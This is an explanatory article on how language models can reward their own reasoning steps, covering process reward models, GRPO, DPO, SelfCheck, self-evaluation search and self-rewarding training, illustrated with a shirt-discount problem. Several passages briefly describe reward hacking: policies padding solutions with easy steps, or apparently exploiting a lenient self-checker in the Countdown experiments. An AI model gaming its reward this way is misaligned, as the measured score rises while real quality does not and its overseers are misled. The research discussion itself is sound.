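# Language models rewarding their own intermediate reasoning steps

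## How a model's own judgement becomes a reward for a reasoning step

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, it usually writes out its working before the answer. Developers improve that working by giving it a score, called a reward, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring text becomes more probable. In the standard recipe for mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from comparing the final answer with a known one or from running the code against tests. But many tasks have no answer key, and people cannot read every line of reasoning a model produces. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), starts from this problem. Researchers have therefore tried to base the reward on the model's verdicts on its own steps, its confidence, or the agreement among its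 answers.

The model is the *policy*, a probability distribution over the next token given all the text so far. A *trajectory* is one sampled solution, from the problem to the final answer. A *step* is a part of that solution, usually a line or a short paragraph, that a reader can judge given what precedes it.

It isn't always obvious where one reasoning step ends and the next begins. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, fine-tuned their model to put each step on a new line. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, found that splitting at blank lines often separates a sentence from the equation it introduces, so they taught their model to divide its reasoning into longer chunks, each with a single purpose.

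### A shirt on sale

A short arithmetic problem serves as the example throughout. A shop takes 25 percent off a $40 shirt and then adds 8 percent tax. How much does the buyer pay?

The correct trajectory has two steps. The discount step subtracts 25 percent of 40 dollars, which is 10, leaving 30 dollars. The tax step multiplies 30 by 1.08 to get 32.40. A faulty trajectory subtracts 25 dollars instead of 25 percent, leaving 15 dollars. Its tax step correctly multiplies 15 by 1.08, but the result, 16.20, is wrong because of the error in the discount step.

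An *outcome reward* depends only on how the trajectory ends, so it is 1 for 32.40 and 0 for 16.20. A *process reward* gives each step a score of its own, and can mark the faulty discount step down while leaving the tax step alone. Deciding which part of a trajectory deserves the praise or the blame is the problem of *credit assignment*, and a glance at the simplest training rule shows why an outcome reward handles it badly. For a problem $x$ and a sampled solution $y$, the rule (REINFORCE) changes the model's parameters in the direction

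$$\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $R$ is the reward, $b$ a baseline such as the average reward on that problem, and $\pi_\theta$ the policy. The sum runs over tokens, but the factor in front is a single number. If it is negative, every token of the faulty trajectory becomes less probable, the blameless tax calculation included. Some of this damage evens out over many samples, since similar tax calculations also turn up in correct trajectories and gain there. With long solutions it evens out slowly, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, still treats the question of which tokens caused a success as an open research problem.

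An outcome reward can also reinforce bad reasoning, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty steps. Lightman and colleagues cite earlier findings that models trained on outcomes regularly reach right answers this way.

### From a score to a change in the model

Most of the methods in this field turn scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), commonly needs a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that prediction with a comparison inside a group. The policy produces $G$ solutions to the same problem, each solution receives a reward $r_i$, and its *advantage* is

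$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose the policy answers the shirt problem four times, twice correctly and twice with the faulty discount. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each correct solution gets an advantage of +1 and each faulty one −1. If only one of the four is correct, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so a correct solution has more weight when it is rare. If all four receive the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal.

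The update then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest, with two brakes. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. For each token GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big)-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}.$$

The clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes the policy for drifting from a fixed reference model. *DeepSeekMath* used a group of 64 samples per question and set $\beta$ to 0.04.

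So far each solution has one advantage, which all its tokens share. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version for step scores. It normalises all the step scores in the group together, and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. With two correct and two faulty shirt solutions, and a scorer that objects only to the faulty discount step, the two versions compare like this:

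| Step | Step score | Advantage, one reward per response | Advantage, one reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trajectory: discount leaves 30 | 1 | +1.00 | +1.15 |
| Correct trajectory: tax gives 32.40 | 1 | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Faulty trajectory: discount leaves 15 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.15 |
| Faulty trajectory: tax gives 16.20 | 1 | −1.00 | +0.58 |

The case for step rewards rests on the last row. The table also suggests a weakness. Early tokens receive credit for the scores of everything after them, so a trajectory with many easy, correct steps earns more than a short one, and a policy can gradually learn to add unnecessary steps.

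*DeepSeekMath* found that step-level supervision beat response-level supervision on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, but this result has not held generally. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude from the wider literature that step scores help most when picking among finished solutions, and that outcome rewards sometimes work better in reinforcement learning. They suspect this is because noisy step scores encourage *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

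The other common training method needs no numerical reward, only a preference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from pairs of responses to the same prompt, a chosen one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and minimise

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w-g_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\beta$ is a constant, and $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gains of the chosen and the rejected response. To get a gain, divide the response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the model before training, and take the logarithm. It is positive if the response has become more probable since training began. The gradient pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. At the very start both gains are 0, so every pair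 has a weight of one half. As the model learns a pair, its weight shrinks towards zero.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in this form compares whole responses, so it has the same credit problem. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes a variant named Step-DPO, which keeps a shared run of correct steps fixed and compares only a correct next step with the first wrong one. In the shirt example, the shared part is just the problem statement, the chosen step ends at 30, and the rejected step ends at 15. The loss does not include the tax step.

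### Process reward models and where their labels come from

Step scores usually come from a *process reward model* (PRM), a separate model that reads a problem and a partial solution and estimates whether the latest step is correct. Training a PRM requires many labelled steps. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), most such labels still come from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations.

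Lightman and colleagues had human annotators mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong step. In the faulty shirt solution, the discount step would get a negative label and the tax step would get none. The training set contained 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To make better use of the annotators' time, the team mostly showed them solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM must have scored at least one step in each wrongly.

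"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested its process reward model (PRM) on 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of hard competition-style questions. A generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the PRM chose the one it rated most likely to be correct at every step. The chosen solutions were right 78.2 percent of the time. A reward model trained only on final answers did slightly better than a simple majority vote and clearly worse than the PRM. Because the two reward models had learned from different data, the team also compared the two methods in a smaller experiment with identical training solutions, and process supervision again did better. The team did not use these scores to train the generator.

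Human labels are expensive, and they are not clean either: *DeepSeekMath* puts the share of wrong annotations in this dataset at roughly 20 percent.

Steps can be scored with less effort by using the known final answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach that answer. The method cuts the solution off after the step, has a model finish it $N$ times (eight in the experiments), and counts the completions that end correctly. The *soft* label is the fraction of completions that are correct, and the *hard* label is 1 if at least one is. Training Mistral-7B on the resulting step rewards raised its accuracy from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH. Training with an outcome reward model instead reached 81.8 and 31.3 percent, about two points lower on each.

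These labels measure whether a step can lead to the right answer, which is slightly different from whether the step is correct. Suppose a model finishes the solution eight times from the faulty discount step. Seven completions tax the 15 dollars, and one goes back, recomputes the discount and ends at 32.40. The soft label is 1/8. The hard label, which Wang and colleagues used for training because it fitted a standard language-model pipeline, is 1, so the wrong step goes into the training set as a good one. Conversely, a correct step gets a hard label of 0 if a later mistake leads every completion to a wrong answer. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with human ones, using seven models to write the completions, and found agreement on only 61 to 67 percent of steps. The larger general-purpose models did no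 better than the small mathematical ones.

Xiong and colleagues get more information from the same completions by comparing success rates before and after a step. If six of eight attempts from the bare problem reach 32.40, but only one of eight does after the subtraction of 25 dollars, the step has cut the success rate from 0.75 to 0.125. A rule based on the ratio of these rates can label the step bad, which the hard label could not do. VinePPO, reviewed in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), uses no PRM. It samples continuations during training and uses their average reward as the baseline at each point in the solution, which is accurate but requires many extra tokens.

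Liu and colleagues call these two meanings of a step label *correctness* and *value*. The tax step in the faulty trajectory is correct given the 15 dollars before it, but it has almost no value because hardly any continuation gets back to 32.40. The relevant similarity for self-reward is that both kinds of label bring in information from outside the policy, through a person's reading or the known answer.

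### Four signals a model can produce about itself

*Intrinsic* rewards depend only on the model's own outputs or probabilities, not on an annotator or answer key. They come in four main forms.

The most direct method is to prompt the model with a step and ask whether it is right. The answer determines whether the step is kept, rewritten or replaced. This does not change the model's weights.

The model's verdicts can also be used to train it. The model scores or compares several of its own candidate steps, and DPO or a similar method trains it to prefer the steps it rated higher over those it rated lower. The updated model then judges the next batch.

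A model's confidence can be computed from its next-token probabilities, without prompting it for a written verdict. A common measure is entropy, $H_t=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$, where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and large when the probability is spread over many tokens, so a confidence reward favours solutions with low entropy.

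A reward based on agreement requires the policy to solve the same problem several times. The most frequent answer becomes a *pseudo-label*, and every solution that reaches it gets a reward of 1. Some versions also consider how consistently the intermediate steps point to the answer. This method can reward a shared mistake. In the shirt example, if three out of four samples subtract 25 dollars, the pseudo-label is 16.20, each faulty solution gets an advantage of +0.58, and the only correct one gets −1.73. GRPO calculates the advantages as before, but the new source of reward reverses their signs. Yang and colleagues warn that agreement is no independent guarantee of correctness, and that entropy is not a probability of being right unless someone has calibrated it against outside evidence.

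Not all of these signals reward individual steps, and a method's name doesn't reliably show whether it does. A *step reward* can give two steps of the same solution different credit, while a *whole-response reward* is one score that training applies to all the tokens alike. Entropy has a value at every token, but the entropy reward that Yang and colleagues set out adds these values over the trajectory and uses the total as a single reward. A hesitant discount step and a fluent tax step therefore receive the same reward. Agreement on final answers scores whole responses by construction. Verdicts can score steps or whole responses, depending on whether the prompt presents one step or a finished solution.

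Step scores can also lose detail when they are combined into one score for a whole solution. To rank complete solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities together, and Wang and colleagues used the lowest step score.

### One set of weights, two roles

It is not obvious why a model's judgement of its own reasoning step should add anything, since the same weights produce both the step and the judgement. If the model misreads "25 percent off" as "25 dollars off" when it writes a step, it may well make the same mistake when it checks the step, and so accept 15 dollars as the sale price of a 40-dollar item.

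One reply is that writing a step and checking it are different tasks, even for the same model. When the model writes the discount step, it samples one of many possible continuations, and if it samples a wrong one, the error stays in the text. When it checks the finished step, it can use a different method from the one that produced it. For example, 15 is less than half of 40, so the price has fallen by more than 50 percent and the step must be wrong. A model's *generation-verification gap* is how much it can gain by filtering its outputs with its own judgements, and this has to be measured.

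For the verdict to reward correct reasoning, the model has to approve correct steps more often than faulty ones. Suppose it approves a correct discount step with probability $p$ and a faulty one with probability $q$, and each approval is worth a reward of 1. The correct step then earns $p-q$ more on average. GRPO subtracts the same mean from both rewards and divides by the same standard deviation, so training favours the step that ends at 30 when $p$ is larger than $q$, and the step that ends at 15 when $q$ is larger. When they are equal, the verdict favours neither step on average. A lenient judge that approves 95 percent of correct steps and 90 percent of faulty ones still favours correct steps, but only weakly. A strict judge strongly favours the faulty step if it shares the misreading that produced it.

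Even a useful verdict may only raise the frequency of correct solutions that the policy could already produce. *DeepSeekMath* reports that its reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained on checked answers, improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several samples but not the chance that at least one of the samples was right. A reward from the model's own judgement carries less information than one trained on checked answers. When the same network writes and judges the steps, $p$ and $q$ also change during training, because each update to the author also changes the judge, and some runs that improve at first later collapse.

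## Asking the model to check its own steps

When a prompt asks a model whether a step is right, the model tends to approve almost everything. Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023), in *SelfCheck*, cite an earlier measurement in which a model called more than 90 percent of answers correct, whether or not they were. They suspect that the checker struggles because it has to understand the step, find what it depends on and judge it all at once. Training text also contains less checking than solving, and a checker is likely to repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote the step.

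### Redoing the step and comparing

*SelfCheck* therefore has the model do the step again. It makes four separate queries for every step. On the faulty discount step of the shirt problem, they would go roughly like this:

1. The model reads the problem and the solution so far, and states in one sentence what the step is for: finding the sale price.
2. It picks out the facts and earlier steps that the step relies on: the shirt costs $40 and the shop takes off 25 percent.
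3. It pursues the same aim from those facts alone, without seeing the original step, and gets 30 dollars.
4. It compares the two results and reports whether the new one supports the old one, contradicts it or is not directly related to it. Here 30 contradicts 15.

The tax step in the same solution would pass, because each check assumes the earlier steps are correct. The regenerated step also isn't fully independent of the original, because the query about the step's purpose includes the original step. If the answer to that query is "subtract 25 dollars from the price", the regenerated step will contain the same error.

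The verdicts then become a single weight for the solution,

$$w = 2\,\sigma(-c-0.3\,u),$$

where $c$ is the number of contradicted steps, $u$ the number of unrelated results, and $\sigma$ the same squashing function as in DPO. A solution with no objections has a weight of 1, and one contradiction lowers it to 0.54. Supported steps add nothing, so a solution can't gain weight by including many easy ones. The solutions then vote on the answer, each with its own weight. *SelfCheck* thus judges steps but spends the result on whole solutions.

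With two solutions per question, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy over a plain majority vote from 71.7 to 74.3 percent on GSM8K, from 59.2 to 64.6 percent on the multiple-choice problems of MathQA, and from 35.8 to 38.0 percent on part of MATH. GPT-4 gained nothing from checking its own GSM8K solutions (87.1 percent before, 86.9 after), but it reached 88.1 percent when the weaker GPT-3.5 checked them. Miao and colleagues attribute this to the two models making different mistakes. The evidence for that is weak, because the outside checker's advantage on MathQA is within the margin of error, and on MATH GPT-4 checked its own work better than GPT-3.5 did.

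A smaller test on 100 MathQA questions compared ways of asking the model to check solutions. The score is the average of the share of correct solutions the checker accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects, so chance is 50 percent. Asking about the whole solution scored 55.0 percent, and asking directly about each step scored 57.2. Having the model extract the step's purpose and the relevant facts before looking for errors scored 63.1. The full procedure, which redoes the step, scored 66.7. In this test, narrowing the question improved the score more than redoing the step, but with 100 questions, a difference of a few points could be noise.

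### Checking during generation

*SelfCheck* waits until a solution is finished. Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, put the check inside the writing process, where it can stop an error before later steps build on it. Their method keeps $k$ partial solutions at a time. It samples $n$ possible next steps for each, scores all $nk$ extended solutions, and keeps $k$ of them. The score is

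$$\mathcal{E}(s^{1:T})=\prod_t P(s^t)^{\lambda}\,C(s^t)^{1-\lambda}.$$

$P$ is the probability the model assigned to the step when writing it. $C$ is the probability that the same model picks "correct" when asked about the step in a multiple-choice question. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in the experiments. The method randomly selects which solutions to keep, favoring those with better scores, so that the final set has some variety for a vote.

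Suppose the policy writes the faulty discount step with probability 0.6 and the correct one with probability 0.3. If the checker gives them 0.2 and 0.8, their scores are 0.35 and 0.49, so the correct step now ranks higher. If the checker makes the same error as the policy and gives them 0.8 and 0.5, their scores are 0.69 and 0.39, and the faulty step stays ahead.

In the main experiments, Codex wrote its reasoning as short Python programs. Guided search raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 72.0 to 80.2 percent with a single solution, and from 80.4 to 85.5 percent with voting. With voting, it also raised token use from 7,400 to 550,000 per problem. To find out whether the extra tokens alone explained the gain, Xie and colleagues compared the methods at equal token use on Llama-2 13B. Guided search was still more accurate on GSM8K, at 46.1 percent compared with 41.8, but scored slightly lower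 on two benchmarks of commonsense questions.

The scores themselves suggest why. On arithmetic, the model's correctness score was clearly higher for right solutions than for wrong ones, and on commonsense questions the two distributions hardly differed. Some wrong arguments scored well because they sounded plausible, and some correct programs scored badly because of clumsy variable names. Both parts of the formula mattered: with only one of them, GSM8K accuracy fell to 74.5 or 77.1 percent. (The paper's labels for those two runs contradict its own formula, so it's unclear which part did better alone.)

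Later work has criticized the idea that such scores verify anything. *Deductive Beam Search* (2024) argues that a language model's confidence cannot establish that a step follows from its premises, and adds a separate score for that. According to *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), models can correct a mistake once told where it is, but cannot find it themselves.

### When a check adds information

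If a policy gets 70 out of 100 steps right and the checker wrongly rejects 10 percent of those 70, then 63 correct steps pass.

If the checker catches 60 percent of the 30 bad steps, it accepts the other 12. The accepted steps are then 63 right out of 75, or 84 percent. If it catches only 10 percent, it accepts 27 bad steps, and 63 of the 90 accepted steps are right, which is 70 percent, the same as before checking. This second checker does no better than discarding a tenth of the steps at random, even though its verdict is right on 66 of the 100 steps.

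In general, if a share $a$ of steps is right, and $p$ and $q$ are again the approval rates for correct and faulty steps, the share of accepted steps that are right is

$$\frac{a\,p}{a\,p+(1-a)\,q}.$$

If a checker passes correct steps with probability $p$ and wrong steps with probability $q$, a pass multiplies the odds that a step is correct by $p/q$. In the useful case that factor is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which raises the odds from 7 to 3 to 21 to 4, or 84 percent. A very strict checker with $p=0.3$ and $q=0.05$ raises the figure to 93 percent but rejects 70 percent of correct steps. *SelfCheck* shows the same tradeoff. As Miao and colleagues raised the weight a MATH solution needed to pass, the share of passing solutions that were correct rose from 34.6 to 50.8 percent, but more correct solutions failed.

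Small differences in accuracy per step compound over a solution. If a solution needs five steps and errors are independent, 70 percent accuracy per step gives a 17 percent chance of getting all five right, while 84 percent accuracy gives a 42 percent chance. This fits the guided search results, where the gain on GSM8K was 5.5 points for the shortest solutions and 9.8 points for those with nine or more steps.

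### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the generation-verification gap a formula that works for any model and task. Let $J(f)$ be the average accuracy of a policy $f$. Let $f[w]$ be the same policy after its own verdicts have reweighted its outputs, for instance by removing everything it rejected. The gap is

$$\text{gap}(f)=J(f[w])-J(f).$$

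In the example above, the gap is 14 points. The *relative* gap divides the gain on each problem by the room left for improvement, here 14 out of 30, or 47 percent. Both gaps depend on the policy producing varied answers, because if it writes 15 dollars every time, even a perfect checker has nothing better to select.

The definition leaves training out because a comparison of accuracy before and after training can include gains that don't come from self-checking. When Song and colleagues trained two mid-sized Qwen-1.5 models on the models' own filtered answers, accuracy rose by more than the gap because the models had learned to put the answer in the format that the test expected.

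The experiments sampled 128 responses per problem from base models (models without chat training) and collected one verdict on each whole response, so they give little evidence about whether a model can locate a bad step. The table gives accuracy and gap for the Qwen-2 family on three tasks. For GSM8K and Sudoku, the model reasons in writing to reach its verdict, while for the trivia questions of Natural Questions, the verdict is based on the probability of the word "Correct".

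| Model size | GSM8K: accuracy, gap | Natural Questions: accuracy, gap | 4×4 Sudoku: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2, +0.2 | 6.5, −0.1 | 0.7, −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 48.8, +1.3 | 13.9, 0.0 | 0.6, 0.0 |
| 7B | 76.4, +2.4 | 29.1, +0.8 | 2.1, −0.1 |
| 72B | 81.7, +2.5 | 41.5, +0.3 | 8.8, +17.0 |

Trivia has almost no gap at any model size, because a model that knows the fact will usually write it down, and a model that doesn't know it has nothing to check against. Surprisingly, only the largest model benefits on Sudoku, where its accuracy nearly triples, even though checking a filled grid is far easier than filling one. So even when a task is easier to verify than to solve, self-checking helps only if the model can do the verification. Song and colleagues guess that smaller models had seen plenty of checked arithmetic in training but few checked Sudoku grids.

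The wording of the request also affects accuracy. For Qwen-1.5 14B on GSM8K, keeping the responses with the highest probability of "Correct" lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, while asking for written reasoning before a yes or no raised it by 1.8. A model also catches partly different errors depending on the request. Qwen-2 72B gained at most 2.5 points from any one type of verdict and 3.7 from keeping only responses that passed all three types, although the same weights produced every verdict.

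With some types of verdict, the relative gap grows steadily with pretraining compute, though chat-trained models did not reliably follow this trend. When Song and colleagues varied the two roles separately, a stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, because the generator's remaining errors are harder to spot. When a model checks itself, both roles improve together, so their effects on the gap partly cancel. The gap also fell close to zero at every model size tested after two or three rounds of training each model on its own filtered GSM8K answers. By then, the model's answers already reflected most of what its own checking could contribute.

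### A model's own errors and other people's

A model may also be worse at correcting an error because the error is its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests this by comparing how models respond to the same errors in their own output and in text from outside. The paper uses the term "self-correction blind spot" for how much worse they do on their own errors, which averaged 64.5 percent across the models tested. The blind spot was smaller for two commercial models, at 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

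The models seem to have the knowledge they need to correct their own errors. They used far more words of correction when an error came from outside than when it was their own, 179.5 percent more on the test built from GSM8K. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after a model's own error often led it to make a correction it would not otherwise have made.

This bears on self-reward less directly than it may seem, because a model that keeps writing after its own mistake is in a different position from one that receives the step in a fresh query, as in *SelfCheck*. The fresh query is closer to the case in which models do better. But changing how the work is presented isn't always enough. When Miao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to check whole solutions, their prompt attributed each one to "a student", and the model still approved most of them.

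### Training on the verdict: Countdown

In the work described so far, the check only selects among outputs. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) uses it as a training reward on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 5 and 7 and a target of 45, $5\times(2+7)$ is a solution. The expression $7\times5+2\times5$ also equals 45 but breaks the rules because it uses the 5 twice. Checking a proposed solution takes a little arithmetic, which is easier than searching for one.

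He and colleagues trained two small base models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. They compared three rewards:

- *Self-verification*: the model reads its own expression along with the numbers and the target, and answers True or False.
- *Trajectory-level entropy*: the average log-probability of the tokens the policy wrote, which is higher for solutions it wrote with confidence.
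- *Ground truth*: a program evaluates the expression.

Most likely, a verdict of True from the model earned a reward of 1 in the self-verification runs and a verdict of False earned 0, and the ground-truth program only measured how often those verdicts were right. The paper's appendix on self-verification prints two checking prompts but no reward formula, and one sentence in the paper can be read as saying that the program scored all three, which would make the comparison meaningless. But He and colleagues describe the "Self-Verify Reward" as the proxy used in training, and they track *reward accuracy*, the share of responses on which the training reward agrees with the ground truth. That share was well below 1, whereas it would have been 1 throughout if the program had supplied the reward.

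The prompts also show that the model judged only the final expression, because they contain none of the working that led to it. The model therefore gave a whole-response reward.

Both models reached higher test accuracy with self-verification than with the entropy reward. Around step 200, reward accuracy dropped, which He and colleagues interpret as the policy trying to exploit the checker. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 0.5, and the true success rate rose throughout, so they conclude that the reward resists hacking.

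The rising success rate is good evidence that the verdicts favoured correct expressions. The recovery of reward accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figure can rise when the policy improves, even if the checker doesn't change. For example, a lenient checker that approves 95 percent of correct expressions and 90 percent of wrong ones would be right 27 percent of the time when 20 percent of the policy's expressions are correct, and 61 percent of the time when 60 percent are correct. The entropy reward was also a weak baseline, since it made models produce repetitive text in the paper's other experiments.

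The smaller base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, learned only with the stricter of two checking prompts. Both prompts list four conditions: the expression must use only the given numbers, use each once, be valid, and reach the right total. The stricter prompt also tells the model to act as a strict verifier, not to look for its own solution, and to answer False at once if the expression is missing or contains words. The instruction-tuned version of the same model improved with both prompts, starting above 60 percent accuracy and ending above 80. He and colleagues did not test which of the added instructions mattered. A plausible guess is the rule about missing or malformed expressions, since a checker that accepts those gives the policy an easy way to earn reward without solving anything.

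### Is this reward external?

He and colleagues contrast intrinsic rewards with *external* ones, which come from data or computation independent of the model's internal state. They class self-verification as external, along with compilers and proof checkers, because it exploits the difference in difficulty between solving and checking. They favor external rewards because, they argue, such a checker stays equally reliable however the policy changes.

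That is true of the program in the ground-truth runs but not of the model's verdict. The model's True or False answer comes from a language model's weights, not a calculator. It depended on the phrasing of the prompt, and its reliability changed during training. By the paper's own definition, the reward is intrinsic. Yang and colleagues make a more useful distinction between signals derived from the model and signals grounded in an environment, such as the result of running a program. Self-verification clearly belongs in the first group. He and colleagues cite a trained proof verifier, DeepSeekMath-V2, in support, but note that its implementation differs from theirs.

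The label does capture a real difference from confidence. An entropy reward measures only how sure the policy was, whereas the Countdown verdict compares an expression with a target and rules that people wrote, and can reject an answer the policy was certain about. Those rules come from outside the model, and they are complete, since any expression that satisfies them is a solution. The shirt problem has no such rules, so to judge whether 15 dollars is the right sale price, the checker has to interpret "25 percent off" itself, and that is the step the policy got wrong.

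## A model that judges its own steps and trains on the verdicts

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model grade its own replies to general requests, which, unlike Countdown, have no complete set of rules. They taught Llama 2 70B to answer and to judge, using a few thousand examples built from human-written and human-ranked replies. The model then wrote four replies to each new prompt and scored each out of five, and the highest- and lowest-scoring replies became a DPO pair. Two rounds of this training raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, from 9.9 to 20.4 percent. But its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent, and its replies more than doubled in length.

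Yuan and colleagues suspect the cause was their prompts, which came from chat conversations and contained little mathematics. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, blame the scoring of whole solutions. A single score can't show which step went wrong, and it is hard to say why a long derivation should get a three rather than a four. The scoring prompt also suited mathematics poorly, because it awarded points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise but none specifically for correct calculation. The faulty shirt solution is relevant, complete and clearly written, so it could get most of the points even though its price of 16.20 is wrong.

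Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the score with a comparison, in which the model picks the better of two candidates for the next step. They tested both kinds of judgement on GPT-4o. Its comparisons of steps agreed with human judgements at a rate of 0.88, but its scores for whole solutions agreed at only 0.32. Its comparisons were also more consistent than its scores, at 0.84 against 0.72.

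The difference in agreement is large, but the test switched both from whole solutions to steps and from scores to comparisons. Scoring was also done with Yuan and colleagues' general-purpose prompt. The two figures may not have the same baseline either, since random guessing would pick the better of two steps half the time but would rarely match the exact score a person gave. The paper does not explain how it counted agreement.

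### One round on the shirt problem

The experiments start from the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematical base models. Ordinary fine-tuning first teaches the base model, $M_0$, to write numbered steps, and to compare two candidate steps and explain the comparison. The resulting model, $M_1$, then generates its own training data.

At each point in a solution, the model samples six candidates for the next step and compares them with one another. A candidate's score is the number of comparisons it wins:

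$$\text{Score}_{l,i}=\sum_{j\neq i} O(s_{l,i},\,s_{l,j}\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_{l-1}).$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $s_{l,i}$ is candidate $i$ for step $l$, and $O$ is 1 if the model judges the first of the two candidates better and 0 otherwise. The table below shows possible candidates for the discount step of the shirt problem. The last column gives scores from a judge that misreads "25 percent off" as "25 dollars off".

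| Candidate | Wins, sound judge | Wins, judge with the misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent of 40 is 10, so the sale price is 30 dollars. | 5 | 3 |
| The sale price is 75 percent of 40, or 30 dollars. | 4 | 2 |
| A quarter of 40 is 10, which leaves 30. | 3 | 1 |
| 40 × 0.75 = 30. | 2 | 0 |
| The discount is 25, so the sale price is 15 dollars. | 1 | 5 |
| 40 − 25 = 15. | 0 | 4 |

The method keeps the candidates with the most and the fewest wins as a preference pair. With the sound judge, the chosen step ends at 30 and the rejected one at 15. With the other judge, the pair is reversed, so training makes the error more likely. Comparing each candidate five times protects against an occasional bad verdict, but not against a misreading that affects all five comparisons.

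Training uses the step-wise form of DPO, with the loss

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g_{\text{best}}-g_{\text{worst}})\big),\qquad g_{\text{best}}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l^{\text{best}}\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_{l-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l^{\text{best}}\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_{l-1})},$$

averaged over all pairs. The gain $g_{\text{worst}}$ has the same form, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy from which training measures the change. If an update makes the chosen step 1.5 times as probable and the rejected step two thirds as probable, the gains are +0.41 and −0.41. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.653.

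This is a true step reward because the loss is computed only on the two steps being compared. The reward is also purely relative, so if all six candidate steps wrongly subtract 25 dollars, one still ranks best, and the model learns to prefer one faulty step to another.

The search continues from the winning step, so the next six candidates all tax a price of 30 dollars. If every candidate gets the same score, the method discards the previous step along with its preference pair, goes back and tries again. This can't happen if each comparison has exactly one winner, because 15 wins can't be divided equally among six candidates. A six-way tie requires draws, or verdicts that depend on which candidate comes first. Draws are likely on easy steps, and the tax step is so simple that all six candidates might be identical. If the rule is applied literally, the method would then discard the useful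 pair from the discount step.

$M_1$ produces pairs from 400 mathematics questions, and training on them gives $M_2$. The same procedure with 800 questions gives $M_3$, and with 1,200 gives $M_4$. In these three rounds the judge's verdicts are the only reward, and the method never compares a final answer with a reference. However, it requires a lot of generated text. Even with one verdict per pair of candidates, an eight-step solution needs 120 written judgements.

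### Accuracy over three rounds

Zhang and colleagues tested each model on six sets of mathematics problems and compared their method with whole-response self-rewarding in the style of Yuan and colleagues. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

| Model and reward | $M_1$ | $M_2$ | $M_3$ | $M_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, step comparisons | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 7B, whole-response scores | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
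| 72B, step comparisons | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |
| 72B, whole-response scores | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |

Step comparisons added 4.4 points to the smaller model and 4.7 to the larger one. Whole-response scores added 1.2 to the smaller model and subtracted 1.3 from the larger one.

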